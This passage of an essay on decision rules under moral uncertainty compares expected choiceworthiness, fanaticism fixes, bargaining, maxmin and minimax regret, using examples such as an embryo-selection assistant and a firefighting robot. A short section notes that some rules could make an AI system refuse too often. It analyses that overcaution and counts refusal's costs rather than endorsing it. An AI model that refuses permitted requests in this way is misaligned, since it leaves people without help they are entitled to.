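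It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, yet someone who has not worked out the thousandth decimal digit of π should still be willing to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays $1 if it is a 7. People may also be unable to tell whether their uncertainty is moral or empirical. Suppose a diner is sure that it is wrong to eat a person, in the moral sense of "person", but unsure whether a chicken is one. The doubt may be about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. If moral and empirical uncertainty called for different rules, the diner might have to find out which kind this was before deciding what to eat, which seems absurd. A designer who is unsure about the moral standing of an embryo could be in the same position.

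Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, question the parallel without claiming to refute it. A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, whereas moral views may have no common unit. They also think that someone who is morally uncertain should look for a good compromise between views rather than a good gamble on which is true. In their example, Jane is giving away a fortune. She has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming pills does five times as much good as one spent on soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which the reverse is true. MEC would have her give all the money to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues would split it 60 to 40, and note that some large philanthropic funders do something similar.

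The objection is stronger on the compromise reading of credences, where it seems unfair to give nothing to a view that 40 per cent of people hold. On the epistemic reading, splitting the money means spending 40 per cent of it where Jane thinks it will probably do less good.

MEC also leaves little room for optional good deeds. In *Moral Uncertainty, Pure Justifiers, and Agent-Centred Options*, Kaczmarek and Lloyd consider a bystander who could save five people from a runaway trolley by letting it crush the bystander's own legs. Common-sense morality permits this sacrifice without requiring it. Under MEC, only one of the two choices is appropriate unless their expected scores are equal, even for someone almost certain that both are permissible. Kaczmarek and Lloyd propose replacing the single score with two, one for how strongly the reasons require an option and one for how strongly they justify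 it.

A similar problem could make an AI system refuse too often. If answering is wrong on one moral view and no better or worse than refusing on every other, MEC favours refusing, however low the credence in the first view. MacAskill and colleagues answer a version of this objection based on Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their income to the very poor. They reply that the choice is rarely neutral on the other views, because a person also has reasons to keep the money. Taking $3,200 as the cost of saving a child's life, they estimate very roughly that someone with at least 10 per cent credence in Singer's conclusion should give, while someone with less than 1 per cent may keep the money. The equivalent for an AI system is to count the drawbacks of refusing, such as a couple having to choose an embryo without information they could have had.

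MacAskill and colleagues assume well-defined credences, and say that anyone without them would have to depart from MEC in whatever way is right for facts with unknown probabilities. So if ambiguity aversion is reasonable in Ellsberg's urn case, their argument from the parallel between moral and factual uncertainty supports it for moral uncertainty too.

### Fanaticism

Averaging makes MEC sensitive to stakes without limit. In *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with a firefighting robot in a burning residential building. The robot reaches a hallway about five minutes before the human firefighters can. A person lies collapsed beyond an open door on the right and will die unless the robot holds back the flames. There is a 50 per cent chance that four residents are still at home behind a closed door on the left. The robot has time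 for only one room.

On a utilitarian view, the robot should choose the left room, where it can expect to save two people instead of one. On a duty-based view, it must help the person it can see in immediate danger. Nearly all the people the robot serves hold the utilitarian view, so that view has a credence of 0.99 and the duty-based view has 0.01.

| Option | Utilitarian view | Duty view | Expected choiceworthiness |
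|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC the robot goes right, so a view with 1 per cent credence determines its choice. With these scores, the robot would go right at any credence in that view above about 1 in 9,000.

Low credence alone does not make such influence objectionable. If two views with equal credence disagree by equal amounts, a third view with 1 per cent credence can reasonably break the tie. Szabo and colleagues therefore define fanaticism as a general weakness in a rule. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, for any set of moral views and any set of options, it is possible to add further views, with a total credence of at most *k*, that fix the final ranking by themselves, even though the original views would have produced a different one. Here *k* lies between 0 and 0.5. Szabo and colleagues call the worst rules, which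 are fanatical for every such *k*, however small, "Pascalian", after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is worth a wager.

Each of the four rules below has its own theorem. The trimmed mean ignores the lowest and highest scores for each option, up to a chosen share of the total credence at each end, and averages the rest. The weighted median takes the middle score, with at most half the credence on views that score the option lower and at most half on views that score it higher.

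| Rule | Room the robot chooses | Credence at which added views can take control |
|---|---|---|
| MEC | right | any, however small |
| Worst-view maximin | right | any, however small |
| Trimmed mean, trimming 10 per cent at each end | left | only above 0.1 |
| Weighted median | left | never below 0.5 |

The second result matters because it shows that caution may not prevent fanaticism. A view with low enough scores can determine the choice under worst-view maximin from any starting point, although a view with equally high stakes but positive scores cannot. For example, if the duty view scored the left room 1,000 and the right room 2,000, each room's lowest score would come from the utilitarian view, so the robot would go left.

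### What the fixes cost

The trimmed mean replaces one problem with another, a sudden jump. With 10 per cent trimming, the duty view has no influence at a credence of 0.10, but at 0.11 it counts in full and sends the robot to the right. A designer whose credence range runs from 0.05 to 0.15 would find that the robot's choice depends on the number they know least about. *Expected Moral Shortfall for Ethical Competence in Decision-making Models* (2026) instead borrows expected shortfall, a measure of how bad a bad situation can get, which concentrates on the extreme scores that trimming removes. If the robot averaged only over the worst 1 per cent of its credence, the duty view alone would determine its choice.

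Under the weighted median, a small minority of views can never control the result, but a large minority can also have no influence. Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that once one view has more than half the credence, the median depends only on that view, whatever the stakes are for the others. An option could be catastrophic according to a view with 49 per cent credence, and this would make no difference. When there are only two views with unequal credences, as in the embryo example, the median follows the more likely one, just as My Favourite Theory does. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming as a compromise and leave the amount for future research. Unlike MEC, both fixes require level comparisons, because the designer has to sort scores from different views into a single order.

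Normalising the scores is another possible solution, but Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, argues that it removes too much of the difference in how important a choice is on each view. Baker imagines someone with equal credence in Singer's demanding morality and in Dudeism, a joke religion based on the film *The Big Lebowski*, which teaches people to take it easy. After normalisation the two views count equally, although the choice is important on only one of them. In the robot's case, with just two options, matching the variances makes the gap between the rooms equally large on both views, so the rule picks the room favoured by the more likely view, just as My Favourite Option does.

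A designer could instead limit the size of the scores. Baker tests a function that leaves small scores almost unchanged but keeps every score between −100 and 100. This prevents a view with 0.001 per cent credence from winning by assigning a stake of a million. But suppose a view with 49 per cent credence favours one option by 100,000, and a view with 51 per cent credence favours another by 10,000. The function shrinks both stakes to about 100, so the second option wins by 51 to 49. MEC would favour the first by 49,000 to 5,100, which seems the better answer.

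### Whether some fanaticism is acceptable

MacAskill and colleagues instead reply that fanaticism is not unique to morality. A tiny chance of an enormous benefit also distorts ordinary expected-value calculations, and whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it here. This reply has some merit. People rightly take precautions against unlikely disasters, so a rule that never let a 1 per cent possibility settle a choice would be bad. Szabo and colleagues themselves note a tension between sensitivity to stakes and sensitivity to credences.

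But a designer can't accept fanaticism without limit either. If a moral view holds that lying is infinitely wrong, any credence in it gives every lie an expected score of minus infinity. Some other view will hold that *not* lying is infinitely wrong in the same situation, and then the expected scores are undefined. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this "simply breaks MEC". They suggest that such views may only rank options, without saying how much worse one is than another, or that the designer should divide credence between several ways of matching the scales. One of these ways gives saving lives the same weight under utilitarianism as lying has under absolutism, and a small credence in utilitarianism scaled this way is enough to permit a lie that saves ten people.

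Baker's objections make this second suggestion look less secure. For any moral theory, there is another that gives the same verdicts for the same reasons but on which the stakes are a million times higher. It is hard to see what evidence could rule out every such theory, and a designer who spreads credence over different scales seems bound to give some to the enormous ones. Baker also doubts that decision theory offers a solution. A ceiling on scores fails if the designer has any credence in a theory without one, and someone unsure whether to be cautious is also unsure whether to use a ceiling at all. Anyone who fully accepted fanaticism would have to prioritise studying high-stakes theories, which Baker expects would lead into comparative religion and mysticism.

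For an AI system, the verdict again depends partly on how credences are read. Szabo and colleagues treat them as levels of support in society, which makes it plainly unfair for 1 per cent of people to control the robot because their view is expressed in larger numbers. On the epistemic reading, a 1 per cent chance of a terrible wrong deserves some weight, but the designer still has to defend the claim that the wrong is so terrible. In the embryo example, if the credence in the restrictive view is only 0.01, MEC ranks Decline first once a unit on that view is worth more than 132 units on the permissive one. Someone who thinks that discarding an embryo is killing a person might well claim a ratio of that size. The designer can at least calculate the ratio above which an unlikely view determines MEC's answer, and treat that answer as unsettled if people could reasonably defend a higher ratio.

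### Bargaining between moral views

Kaczmarek and colleagues propose that the decision-maker imagine the moral views as people negotiating a deal. Each person gets a share of the resources equal to the credence in their view, and they may trade. They reach an agreement only if it is better for all of them than what would happen without one. To choose between possible agreements, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement with the largest product of the views' gains.

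In their example, Jane is torn equally between a view that welcomes the creation of happy people and a view that condemns creating anyone. Half of her money would go to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects would cancel out, scoring 0 on both views. Giving everything to malaria nets scores 3 on both, so the representatives agree to that, and the product of their gains is 9. If one view's scores were all multiplied by 10, the product would be 90, but malaria nets would still have the highest product. Scaling up all of a view's scores therefore gives it no advantage, and the designer does not need a common scale.

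A moral policy is harder to divide than a sum of money. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest holding a draw to decide which view chooses, with each view's chance equal to its credence, and letting the views' representatives make agreements beforehand. In the embryo example, both representatives would accept Qualified help for certain only if the credence in the restrictive view were between 0.6 and 0.75, which is above the designer's range. At lower credences they could agree only on a lottery. In the robot example, the representatives have nothing to trade, and one version of the proposal then chooses the option most likely to win the draw, which is the left room. This version avoids fanaticism, but in a choice between two options it is again equivalent to My Favourite Option, and it would choose the reckless option in the 51 to 49 case.

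Bargaining does better when the representatives can trade across several decisions. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) had already developed a related method in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss one of their cases, in which Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to fund homeless people or the prevention of human extinction. She has equal credence in two views, one that gives much more weight to the second decision and one that gives much more weight to the first. If the representatives bargain over both decisions at once, each gets its way on the one that matters more on its view, so Jenny lets the two die and funds the prevention of extinction. If they bargain over the decisions separately, each decision is settled by a coin toss.

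The outcome therefore depends on which decisions go into the same negotiation. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think any grouping smaller than a plan for one's whole life is arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a person should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on at the time. An AI company can decide on many policies at once, so by that standard it should negotiate embryo selection together with euthanasia, abortion and every other contested question it is settling. A moral view might then lose on embryo selection in return for a concession on another question. An early abstract of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's paper called bargaining somewhat less prone to fanaticism than MEC but tentatively judged MEC superior. The published version, as Kaczmarek and colleagues quote it, finds bargaining neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

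## Maxmin: choosing by the worst case

MEC lets good results on some moral views outweigh a bad result on another. The maxmin rules instead rank options by their worst case. Two of these rules are easy to confuse. One takes the worst case over moral views, and the other takes it over credences.

Worst-view maximin gives option A the lowest score it has on any view, and chooses the option for which this number is highest:

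V(A) = min {CW₁(A), CW₂(A), …, CWₙ(A)}

Credences do not appear in this formula. Maxmin over the credence range keeps them. It takes an option's expected choiceworthiness at every set of credences C that the designer cannot rule out, and uses the lowest result:

V(A) = min over all C in the range of {C₁ × CW₁(A) + C₂ × CW₂(A) + … + Cₙ × CWₙ(A)}

In the embryo example, MEC and the two maxmin rules choose three different policies.

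| Rule | Help | Qualified help | Decline | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEC at the best guess of 0.3 | 4 | 2.5 | 0.6 | Help |
| Maxmin over credences from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.2 | Qualified help |
| Worst-view maximin | −10 | −1 | 0 | Decline |

In the second row, Help and Qualified help do worst when the credence in the restrictive view is 0.5. Decline does worst when that credence is 0.1, because only the restrictive view gives any credit for declining.

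### The width of the range

MEC and worst-view maximin are the two extremes of maxmin over a credence range. If the range is a single point, each option has only one expected score, and the rule becomes MEC. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the rule becomes worst-view maximin, because an option's expected score is never below its lowest score and equals it when all the credence is on the view that gives that score.

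Between the extremes, a wider range leads to a more cautious policy. If the bottom of the designer's range stays at 0.1, the rule chooses Help when the top is below 0.4, Qualified help when it is between 0.4 and 0.76, and Decline when it is above 0.76. Whoever sets the range therefore sets the degree of caution, and an outsider cannot tell whether a wide range reflects limited evidence or a timid company.

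*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper about factual uncertainty, calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another if the first has at least as high an expected utility on every probability in the set, and "subjectively rational" if the first option's lowest expected utility is at least as high as the second's. By the first standard, bold and cautious designers can agree to drop Decline, because Qualified help has a higher expected utility throughout the range. Caution matters only for the choice between Help and Qualified help, which changes at 0.4.

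### Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms

Maxmin over a set of probabilities comes from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler used it in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989) to explain the usual choices in Ellsberg's two-urn example. The player knows too little about the second urn to settle on one probability, so they consider a set of them and value each bet by its lowest expected utility across that set. Gilboa and Schmeidler then worked out the conditions a person's preferences must meet for this rule to describe their choices.

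Expected utility theory shares most of their conditions. Under these shared conditions, the person can compare any two bets and does so consistently. A bet that is at least as good in every possible state of the world is at least as good overall. Small changes in the odds do not abruptly change the person's preferences, and the person prefers some bets to others. The remaining two conditions concern mixtures of bets. In an even mixture, a fair coin decides which of two bets pays out.

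Under expected utility, mixing two bets with the same third bet, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two is better. Most people are indifferent between betting on red and betting on black in the second urn. If each of these bets is mixed evenly with a bet on black, the bet on black stays the same, but the bet on red becomes a coin toss between betting on red and betting on black, which wins half the time whatever the urn contains. Expected utility theory requires the player to remain indifferent, but the coin toss has removed the ambiguity, so a cautious player has a reason to prefer it.

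Gilboa and Schmeidler therefore weaken the requirement to certainty independence, which applies only when the third bet pays the same prize in every state. Mixing two bets with a certain $50 dilutes both equally and hedges neither, so it gives the player no reason to change which one they prefer. The other condition, uncertainty aversion, requires a mixture of two equally good bets to be at least as good as either one. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if the person ranks bets by their lowest expected utility over some set of probabilities.

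These results concern uncertainty about facts, and applying them to moral views raises two difficulties. First, Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set of probabilities from a person's preferences, so the set reflects the person's temperament as well as their information, but a designer starts from the credences that the evidence leaves open. The theorem shows that maxmin is a coherent way to choose, but not that those credences are the right set to use. Second, certainty independence needs an option with the same value in every state. A payment of $50 is worth the same whichever ball is drawn, but an option can be equally choiceworthy on every moral view only if levels of choiceworthiness can be compared across views.

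### Softer versions

Several rules give the worst case some weight without letting it alone determine the choice. In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its worst and best outcomes, and he then extended the idea to ranges of expected values, as *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013) describes. Economists now call the extended rule alpha-maxmin. The weight on the worst case, α, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the rule is ordinary maxmin. *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity* (2026) points out that alpha-maxmin has a practical advantage over the smooth ambiguity rule because it uses the set of probabilities without needing a weight for each one.

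An example in the 2013 paper shows how fragile pure maxmin can be. Maxmin rejects one of the options, but alpha-maxmin chooses it for every α below 944/944.1, or about 0.9999, so almost any weight on the best case reverses the choice. The option's worst case must therefore be only slightly lower than its rival's, and its best case far higher.

Ellsberg did not recommend pure maxmin either. In his 1961 article, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, he objects that it ignores probability judgements for which there is evidence. He proposes a weighted average of the expected value at the best guess and the lowest expected value that seems reasonable, where the weight on the best guess, ρ, reflects the chooser's confidence in it. With ρ at 1/4, and utilities of 6 for $100 and 0 for nothing, bet A in the three-colour urn scores 2 and B scores 0.5, while D scores 4 and C scores 2.5. The rule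 therefore ranks A above B and D above C, as most people do.

Epsilon-contamination is similar, but it needs no credence range. Nishimura and Ozaki (2002), in *An Axiomatic Approach to ε-contamination*, describe someone who is mostly confident in one probability but fears there is a chance ε that it is completely wrong and they know nothing. The set contains every mixture that gives weight 1 − ε to the best guess and weight ε to any probability. With a best guess of 0.3 and ε at 0.2, the credence in the restrictive view could be anything from 0.24 to 0.44. Nishimura and Ozaki show that maxmin over this set reduces to a simple formula, which the table gives in terms of moral views.

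| Rule | Score of an option | Qualified help beats Help if |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-maxmin | α × lowest expected score in the range + (1 − α) × highest | α is above 0.75 |
| Ellsberg's rule | ρ × expected score at the best guess + (1 − ρ) × lowest in the range | ρ is below 0.5 |
| Epsilon-contamination | (1 − ε) × expected score at the best guess + ε × lowest score on any view | ε is above about 0.14 |

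Epsilon-contamination suits a designer who can name a best guess but cannot defend the endpoints of a range. But it gives weight ε to the worst score on any listed view, no matter how implausible that view is. If ε is 0.2 and some fringe view scores Help at −1,000, that view lowers Help's total by about 200 points. Ellsberg's rule avoids this because it uses only credences that seem reasonable.

Ellsberg also acknowledged that rules of this kind favour familiar courses of action, whose prospects people believe they understand, over innovations, even when the familiar course carries high risks. He added that this belief may be self-deceptive. For an AI system, the familiar course is often to refuse or to do what existing services do, and a cautious rule may favour it only because nobody has examined its drawbacks as closely as those of the alternatives.

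### The lockdown example

*Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (van de Poel, 2025) gives the clearest comparison of MEC and worst-view maximin on the same moral problem. In its example, a government must decide on a lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic. The government knows what each option would lead to but is unsure how to judge the results. It has some credence in a utilitarian view, a social justice view that gives special weight to protecting the most vulnerable, and a libertarian view that objects to restrictions on freedom. The scores are hypothetical.

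| Option | Utilitarian (credence 0.3) | Social justice (0.5) | Libertarian (0.2) | Expected score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lockdown | 30 | 10 | 60 | 26 | 10 |
| Partial lockdown | 50 | 20 | 5 | 26 | 5 |
| Full lockdown | 20 | 50 | 0 | 31 | 0 |

MEC chooses a full lockdown, and maximin chooses no lockdown. Both kinds of lockdown get their lowest score from the libertarian view, so that view determines maximin's choice with a credence of 0.2, and the choice would be the same with a credence of 0.002. Maximin's choice is the worst of the three options on the social justice view, which has the highest credence.

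The result also depends on where the libertarian scale starts. If all three libertarian scores were 6 points higher, the lowest scores would be 10, 11 and 6, and maximin would switch to a partial lockdown. MEC would still choose a full one.

Epsilon-contamination, a softer rule, would have stayed closer to MEC. With van de Poel's credences as the best guess, it ranks a full lockdown first until ε reaches one third. A government would therefore have to distrust its credences a good deal before caution led it to drop the lockdown.

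Van de Poel does see one advantage in maximin. Governments owe the public reasons for imposing risks, and "the calculation favours a full lockdown" is a weak reason. A government that uses maximin can name the particular wrong it is trying to avoid, and an AI company could do the same. But the reason is only as good as the view behind it, and here the government would have to tell vulnerable people that it left them exposed because of a view it thinks is probably false. Van de Poel rejects both rules in favour of open deliberation about the competing reasons.

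### Neglect of likelihood

*Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, by the economist Harsanyi (1975), is the best-known attack on maximin. It responds to the philosopher John Rawls, who had argued that people choosing their society's basic rules without knowing their own place in it would use maximin. Harsanyi imagines a New Yorker with two job offers, a dull and badly paid one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that involves a flight. Because the plane might crash, a New Yorker following maximin would have to stay, however small the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job. The same reasoning would rule out ever crossing a street or getting married.

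Harsanyi thinks maximin leads to sensible choices only when expected utility leads to much the same choices, and that maximin is wrong when the two clearly differ.

The job example is a strong objection to worst-view maximin but a much weaker one to maxmin over a range, which ignores likelihood only to the extent that the chooser is unsure of it. Suppose death scores −1,000,000, the Chicago job 100 and the New York job 10, and the New Yorker thinks the chance of a crash is somewhere between one in ten million and one in a million. Even at the top of that range, Chicago has an expected score of about 99, compared with 10 for New York, so a New Yorker following maxmin would take the plane.

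In Harsanyi's second example, a doctor has enough of an antibiotic to treat only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Rawls's principle favours the cancer patient, who is worse off. This is an objection to taking the worst case over people, not over moral views. A designer can use a maxmin rule without giving priority to the worst-off person, because that priority is itself one of the contested views.

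### Which views to admit, and how to compare their levels

Szabo and colleagues proved that, under worst-view maximin, an added view with low enough scores can always determine the choice, so the designer needs a test for which views to admit. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends maximin for environmental policy, would consider only "credible threats". But Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, observes that anyone who dismisses a threat as not credible has already judged it very unlikely. The test therefore uses credences as a single cut-off, counting views just above it in full and ignoring those just below it.

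Such judgements also become outdated. Sunstein remarks that genetically modified crops and nuclear power, which earlier writers used as model cases for maximin, now look out of date. No accident record can discredit a moral view, so a designer may find it even harder to know when to remove one from the list.

Under maxmin over a credence range, a view's influence depends on the highest credence the range allows it. If a view scores an option at −10,000 and its credence lies between 0 and 0.01, it can lower that option's result by about 100 points. If the top of the range were 0.001, it could lower the result by about 10. An extreme view can still dominate, but the designer can see which number causes this and argue about it.

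Both rules also depend on level comparisons. In the embryo example, adding 10 points to every restrictive score makes maxmin over the range select Help instead of Qualified help. One way to justify the comparisons is to set each view's zero at the line between what it permits and what it forbids. If the views also share a unit, this common zero makes all their levels comparable. This works well for views built around duties and rights, but less well for utilitarianism, which ranks options but draws no obvious line between permissible and wrong.

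### When every option has a terrible worst case

A worst-case rule gives little guidance when no option is safe. Sunstein imagines a society facing 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, and as many lesser hazards of known probability, some as high as 90 per cent. The society can remove any of these dangers, but only at a high cost. Under maximin, it would spend on the catastrophes first, and after removing one or two it may have no money left for the lesser hazards, even those that are extremely bad and will almost certainly happen.

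Contested moral questions can have the same structure. Suppose the designer of the embryo assistant adds one view on which any ranking is complicity in killing, and another on which withholding lawful medical help is a grave wrong. If each wrong scores −1,000, all three policies have the same worst case and worst-view maximin cannot choose between them. The designer could break the tie by comparing the second-lowest scores, as Rawls did when two societies were equally good for their worst-off members. But if the second view scored Decline at −999, worst-view maximin would choose Decline because of a one-point difference that nobody could justify.

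Setting a floor is less brittle than maxmin. Sunstein cites experiments in which most people, when choosing how to distribute goods, preferred the highest average subject to a minimum for everyone over both the highest average alone and the best result for the worst off. A designer could similarly rule out any policy that scores below some floor on a credible view, then apply MEC to the rest. In the original example, a floor of −5 rules out Help, and MEC then chooses Qualified help. Van de Poel also suggests avoiding outcomes that would be unacceptable on any credible moral theory. He accepts that sometimes no option will pass, and that the decision-maker must then look for the least unacceptable one.

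### Irreversible harm and Sunstein's test

The case for maximin is strongest when a mistake would be grave and permanent and avoiding it requires giving up little. Rawls called it a rule of thumb for special circumstances, in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles of unknown odds. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist.

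Sunstein argues that whether regulators facing uncertain facts should use maximin depends on how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and on what they lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring annual net benefits of $2 billion or a net loss of $10 million, with unknown probabilities. Maximin would ban it, which Sunstein thinks would be a mistake if the country can easily absorb the loss. Maximin would be much more attractive if lives were at stake and banning the technology meant giving up little.

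Critics often say that maximin makes sense only for people who are infinitely risk-averse. Sunstein rejects this where probabilities are wholly unknown, because there is then no known risk to be averse to. He concedes that it has some force where the probability lies within known bounds, such as 0.02 to 0.05 per cent. A designer with a credence range is in this second position, so Sunstein's defence supports maxmin over the range more strongly than it supports the worst-view rule.

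The embryo example does not meet the test for using worst-view maximin. Helping scores −10 on the restrictive view, which is bad but not catastrophic, and not helping loses a good deal of value on the permissive view. The irreversibility of choosing an embryo is not enough to justify the rule either, because the choice is equally irreversible if the couple make it without the assistant's help.

A better candidate is the case of a hospital system that could withdraw treatment from an unconscious patient at once or wait a day for a doctor. Suppose one view counts immediate withdrawal as killing and scores it at −1,000, other views score a day's delay at −1, and everything else scores 0. Waiting is clearly right, and maximin selects it. MEC also selects it at any credence in the first view above about one in a thousand, much as Harsanyi would predict. But maximin lets the hospital justify waiting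 without naming a credence.

Worst-view maximin does not account for what is lost through caution, which is Sunstein's second question. It would choose Decline whether Help scored 10 or 10 million on the permissive view. Maxmin over the range from 0.1 to 0.5 does take that score into account, and would switch from Qualified help to Help if the score rose above 13.

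## Minimax regret: limiting the largest mistake

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage put forward a rule that, unlike worst-view maximin, takes account of what a cautious policy gives up. Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best available one on each moral view, then chooses the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The largest regret of option A is:

R(A) = max over all views *i* of {highest CWᵢ of any option − CWᵢ(A)}

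In Savage's rule, regret is a difference between two scores, not the emotion psychologists study when people avoid choices they expect to feel bad about later. It also differs from cumulative regret in machine learning, which is the total reward a system loses over many rounds compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. A learning system can reduce that loss because it observes its rewards, but a designer can't learn from later events which moral view was correct.

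### Building the regret table

In the embryo example, Help has the highest score on the permissive view, 10, and Decline has the highest on the restrictive view, 2. An option's regret on each view is the highest score on that view minus the option's own score.

| Option | Regret on the permissive view | Regret on the restrictive view | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 10 − 10 = 0 | 2 − (−10) = 12 | 12 |
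| Qualified help | 10 − 4 = 6 | 2 − (−1) = 3 | 6 |
| Decline | 10 − 0 = 10 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 10 |

Qualified help is the minimax-regret choice. Needless refusal counts in the same way as wrongful help, since declining falls 10 points short of the best option if the permissive view is correct, and helping falls 12 points short if the restrictive view is correct. Help would become the choice if its score under the permissive view rose above 16, because Qualified help would then fall more than 12 points short under that view.

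Maximin and minimax regret can lead to different choices when one option is the status quo, as an example involving factual uncertainty shows. In *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024), a planner knows people's welfare under the status quo, on a scale from 0 to 1. A vote reveals how many would be better off under a new policy, but not by how much. Maximin keeps the status quo whatever the vote shows. Minimax regret adopts the new policy if the share of people who prefer it is greater than the average welfare under the status quo, so if that average is 0.6, more than 60 per cent must prefer the new policy. The two rules would differ in the same way for an AI company that treats refusal as its status quo.

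### Levels and units

Like MEC, minimax regret requires unit comparisons between moral views but not level comparisons. Qualified help remains the choice as long as one restrictive unit is worth between 0.5 and about 3.3 permissive units. The rule selects Help below that range and Decline above it.

*Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) describes a practical advantage of not comparing levels. British energy planners do not know whether homes will switch to hydrogen heating. If they do, the country will have to pay for hydrogen infrastructure, however much electricity capacity the planners buy. Under a rule that minimises the highest total cost, that expense can determine how much capacity they buy, even though their decision does not affect it. Calculating regret removes the expense, because it is the same for every option. Similarly, a moral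 view on which everything the assistant could do is gravely wrong has little influence under minimax regret unless it also treats some options as much worse than others.

Levels still play a role. The economist Manski (2023) notes in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* that maximin and minimax regret choose the same option when the best achievable result is the same in every state. Adding 8 to the restrictive view's scores gives both views a best score of 10, and worst-view maximin then chooses Qualified help, as minimax regret does. Minimax regret is therefore equivalent to worst-view maximin after the views' scores are shifted so that their best available options score the same. This is a reasonable convention for a designer who cannot compare levels, but the shift can change whenever the list of options changes.

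### Regret across the credence range

The second version of the rule uses the designer's credences. At each credence in the range, it compares an option's expected choiceworthiness with the highest expected choiceworthiness of any option at that credence.

| Option | Regret at a credence of 0.1 | Regret at a credence of 0.5 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help | 8 − 8 = 0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 | 1.5 |
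| Qualified help | 8 − 3.5 = 4.5 | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 4.5 |
| Decline | 8 − 0.2 = 7.8 | 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 | 7.8 |

With two views, an option's largest regret always occurs at one end of the range, so these columns are enough. The rule now chooses Help. The first version measured Help's regret with full credence in the restrictive view, but the designer has ruled out any credence in that view above 0.5. At 0.5, Help is 1.5 points behind the best option, while at 0.1 Qualified help is 4.5 points behind.

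Maxmin over the same range chose Qualified help because it used only each option's lowest expected score and ignored what Qualified help gives up at low credences. MEC chose Help at the best guess of 0.3, as minimax regret did. When a designer with two moral views has only two options, minimax regret over a credence range picks whichever one MEC would pick at the midpoint. *Using Ordinal Voting* reaches a similar result for its planner. The two-option result applies here because Decline is never the best option within the designer's range, so it does not affect the regrets of the other two, and the midpoint is 0.3. If the designer's best guess were 0.45, MEC would choose Qualified help and the two rules would disagree.

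A wide enough range still leads to caution. If the range starts at 0.1, minimax regret selects Help until the top of the range reaches about 0.66 and Qualified help after that, whereas maxmin stops selecting Help when the top reaches 0.4. When the range runs from 0 to 1, the second version gives the same result as the first.

Statisticians often measure regret over a set of probabilities differently, by comparing each option with the best one in each state and then averaging those gaps (Halpern and Leung, 2013, *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*; Lim and Park, 2026, *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*). This compares the designer with somebody who knows which moral view is correct, rather than somebody who knows only the right credence. On this measure, the largest regrets are 6 for Help, 5.7 for Qualified help and 9 for Decline, so Qualified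 help narrowly wins.

The choice of benchmark therefore determines the policy. At a credence of 0.5, even the best option has an expected regret of 4.5 by Halpern and Leung's measure, which no designer could have avoided without knowing the moral truth. Comparing options at each credence excludes this regret and counts only the loss from not knowing the credence. That seems the better measure of the loss due to ambiguity. But it assumes that there is a right credence, which is easier to accept when credences represent shares of public support than when they represent confidence in a moral claim.

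### Manski's case for regret in public policy

Manski has spent more than twenty years studying how governments should choose policies when they cannot predict the results. Manski thinks much policy analysis suffers from "incredible certitude," meaning that analysts make assumptions they cannot defend, because politicians and the public want a single answer. A planner who finds no probability distribution credible should be able to decide without inventing one.

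Manski prefers minimax regret to maximin because maximum regret measures how much the planner's ignorance harms the quality of the decision. A policy with a small maximum regret is close to the best one in every state the planner considers possible. An AI company could justify its choice to the public in the same way, by saying that Qualified help falls no more than 6 points short of the best policy on either moral view, although it would also have to explain what a point means.

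Anderson and Zachary offer modest evidence that minimax regret also does better on average. They drew random costs for three options in two equally likely scenarios. Minimising the highest cost led to an average cost of 0.343, compared with 0.329 for minimax regret. The advantage is small and depends on the scenarios being equally likely, which a designer may not be able to assume.

Manski's examples are mostly about uncertain facts, such as how patients respond to a treatment. The closest case to moral uncertainty is his work on climate policy with the economists Stephen DeCanio and Alan Sanstad, which treats both the discount rate and the climate models as uncertain. The discount rate determines how much benefits to future people count today, and people disagree about it partly on moral grounds. Manski also allows for uncertainty about the welfare function, the formula that scores each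 outcome for society. But his reason is that a planner may not know what the population wants, which is a question of fact. Applying minimax regret to rival moral views is an extension of this work.

### An option nobody would choose

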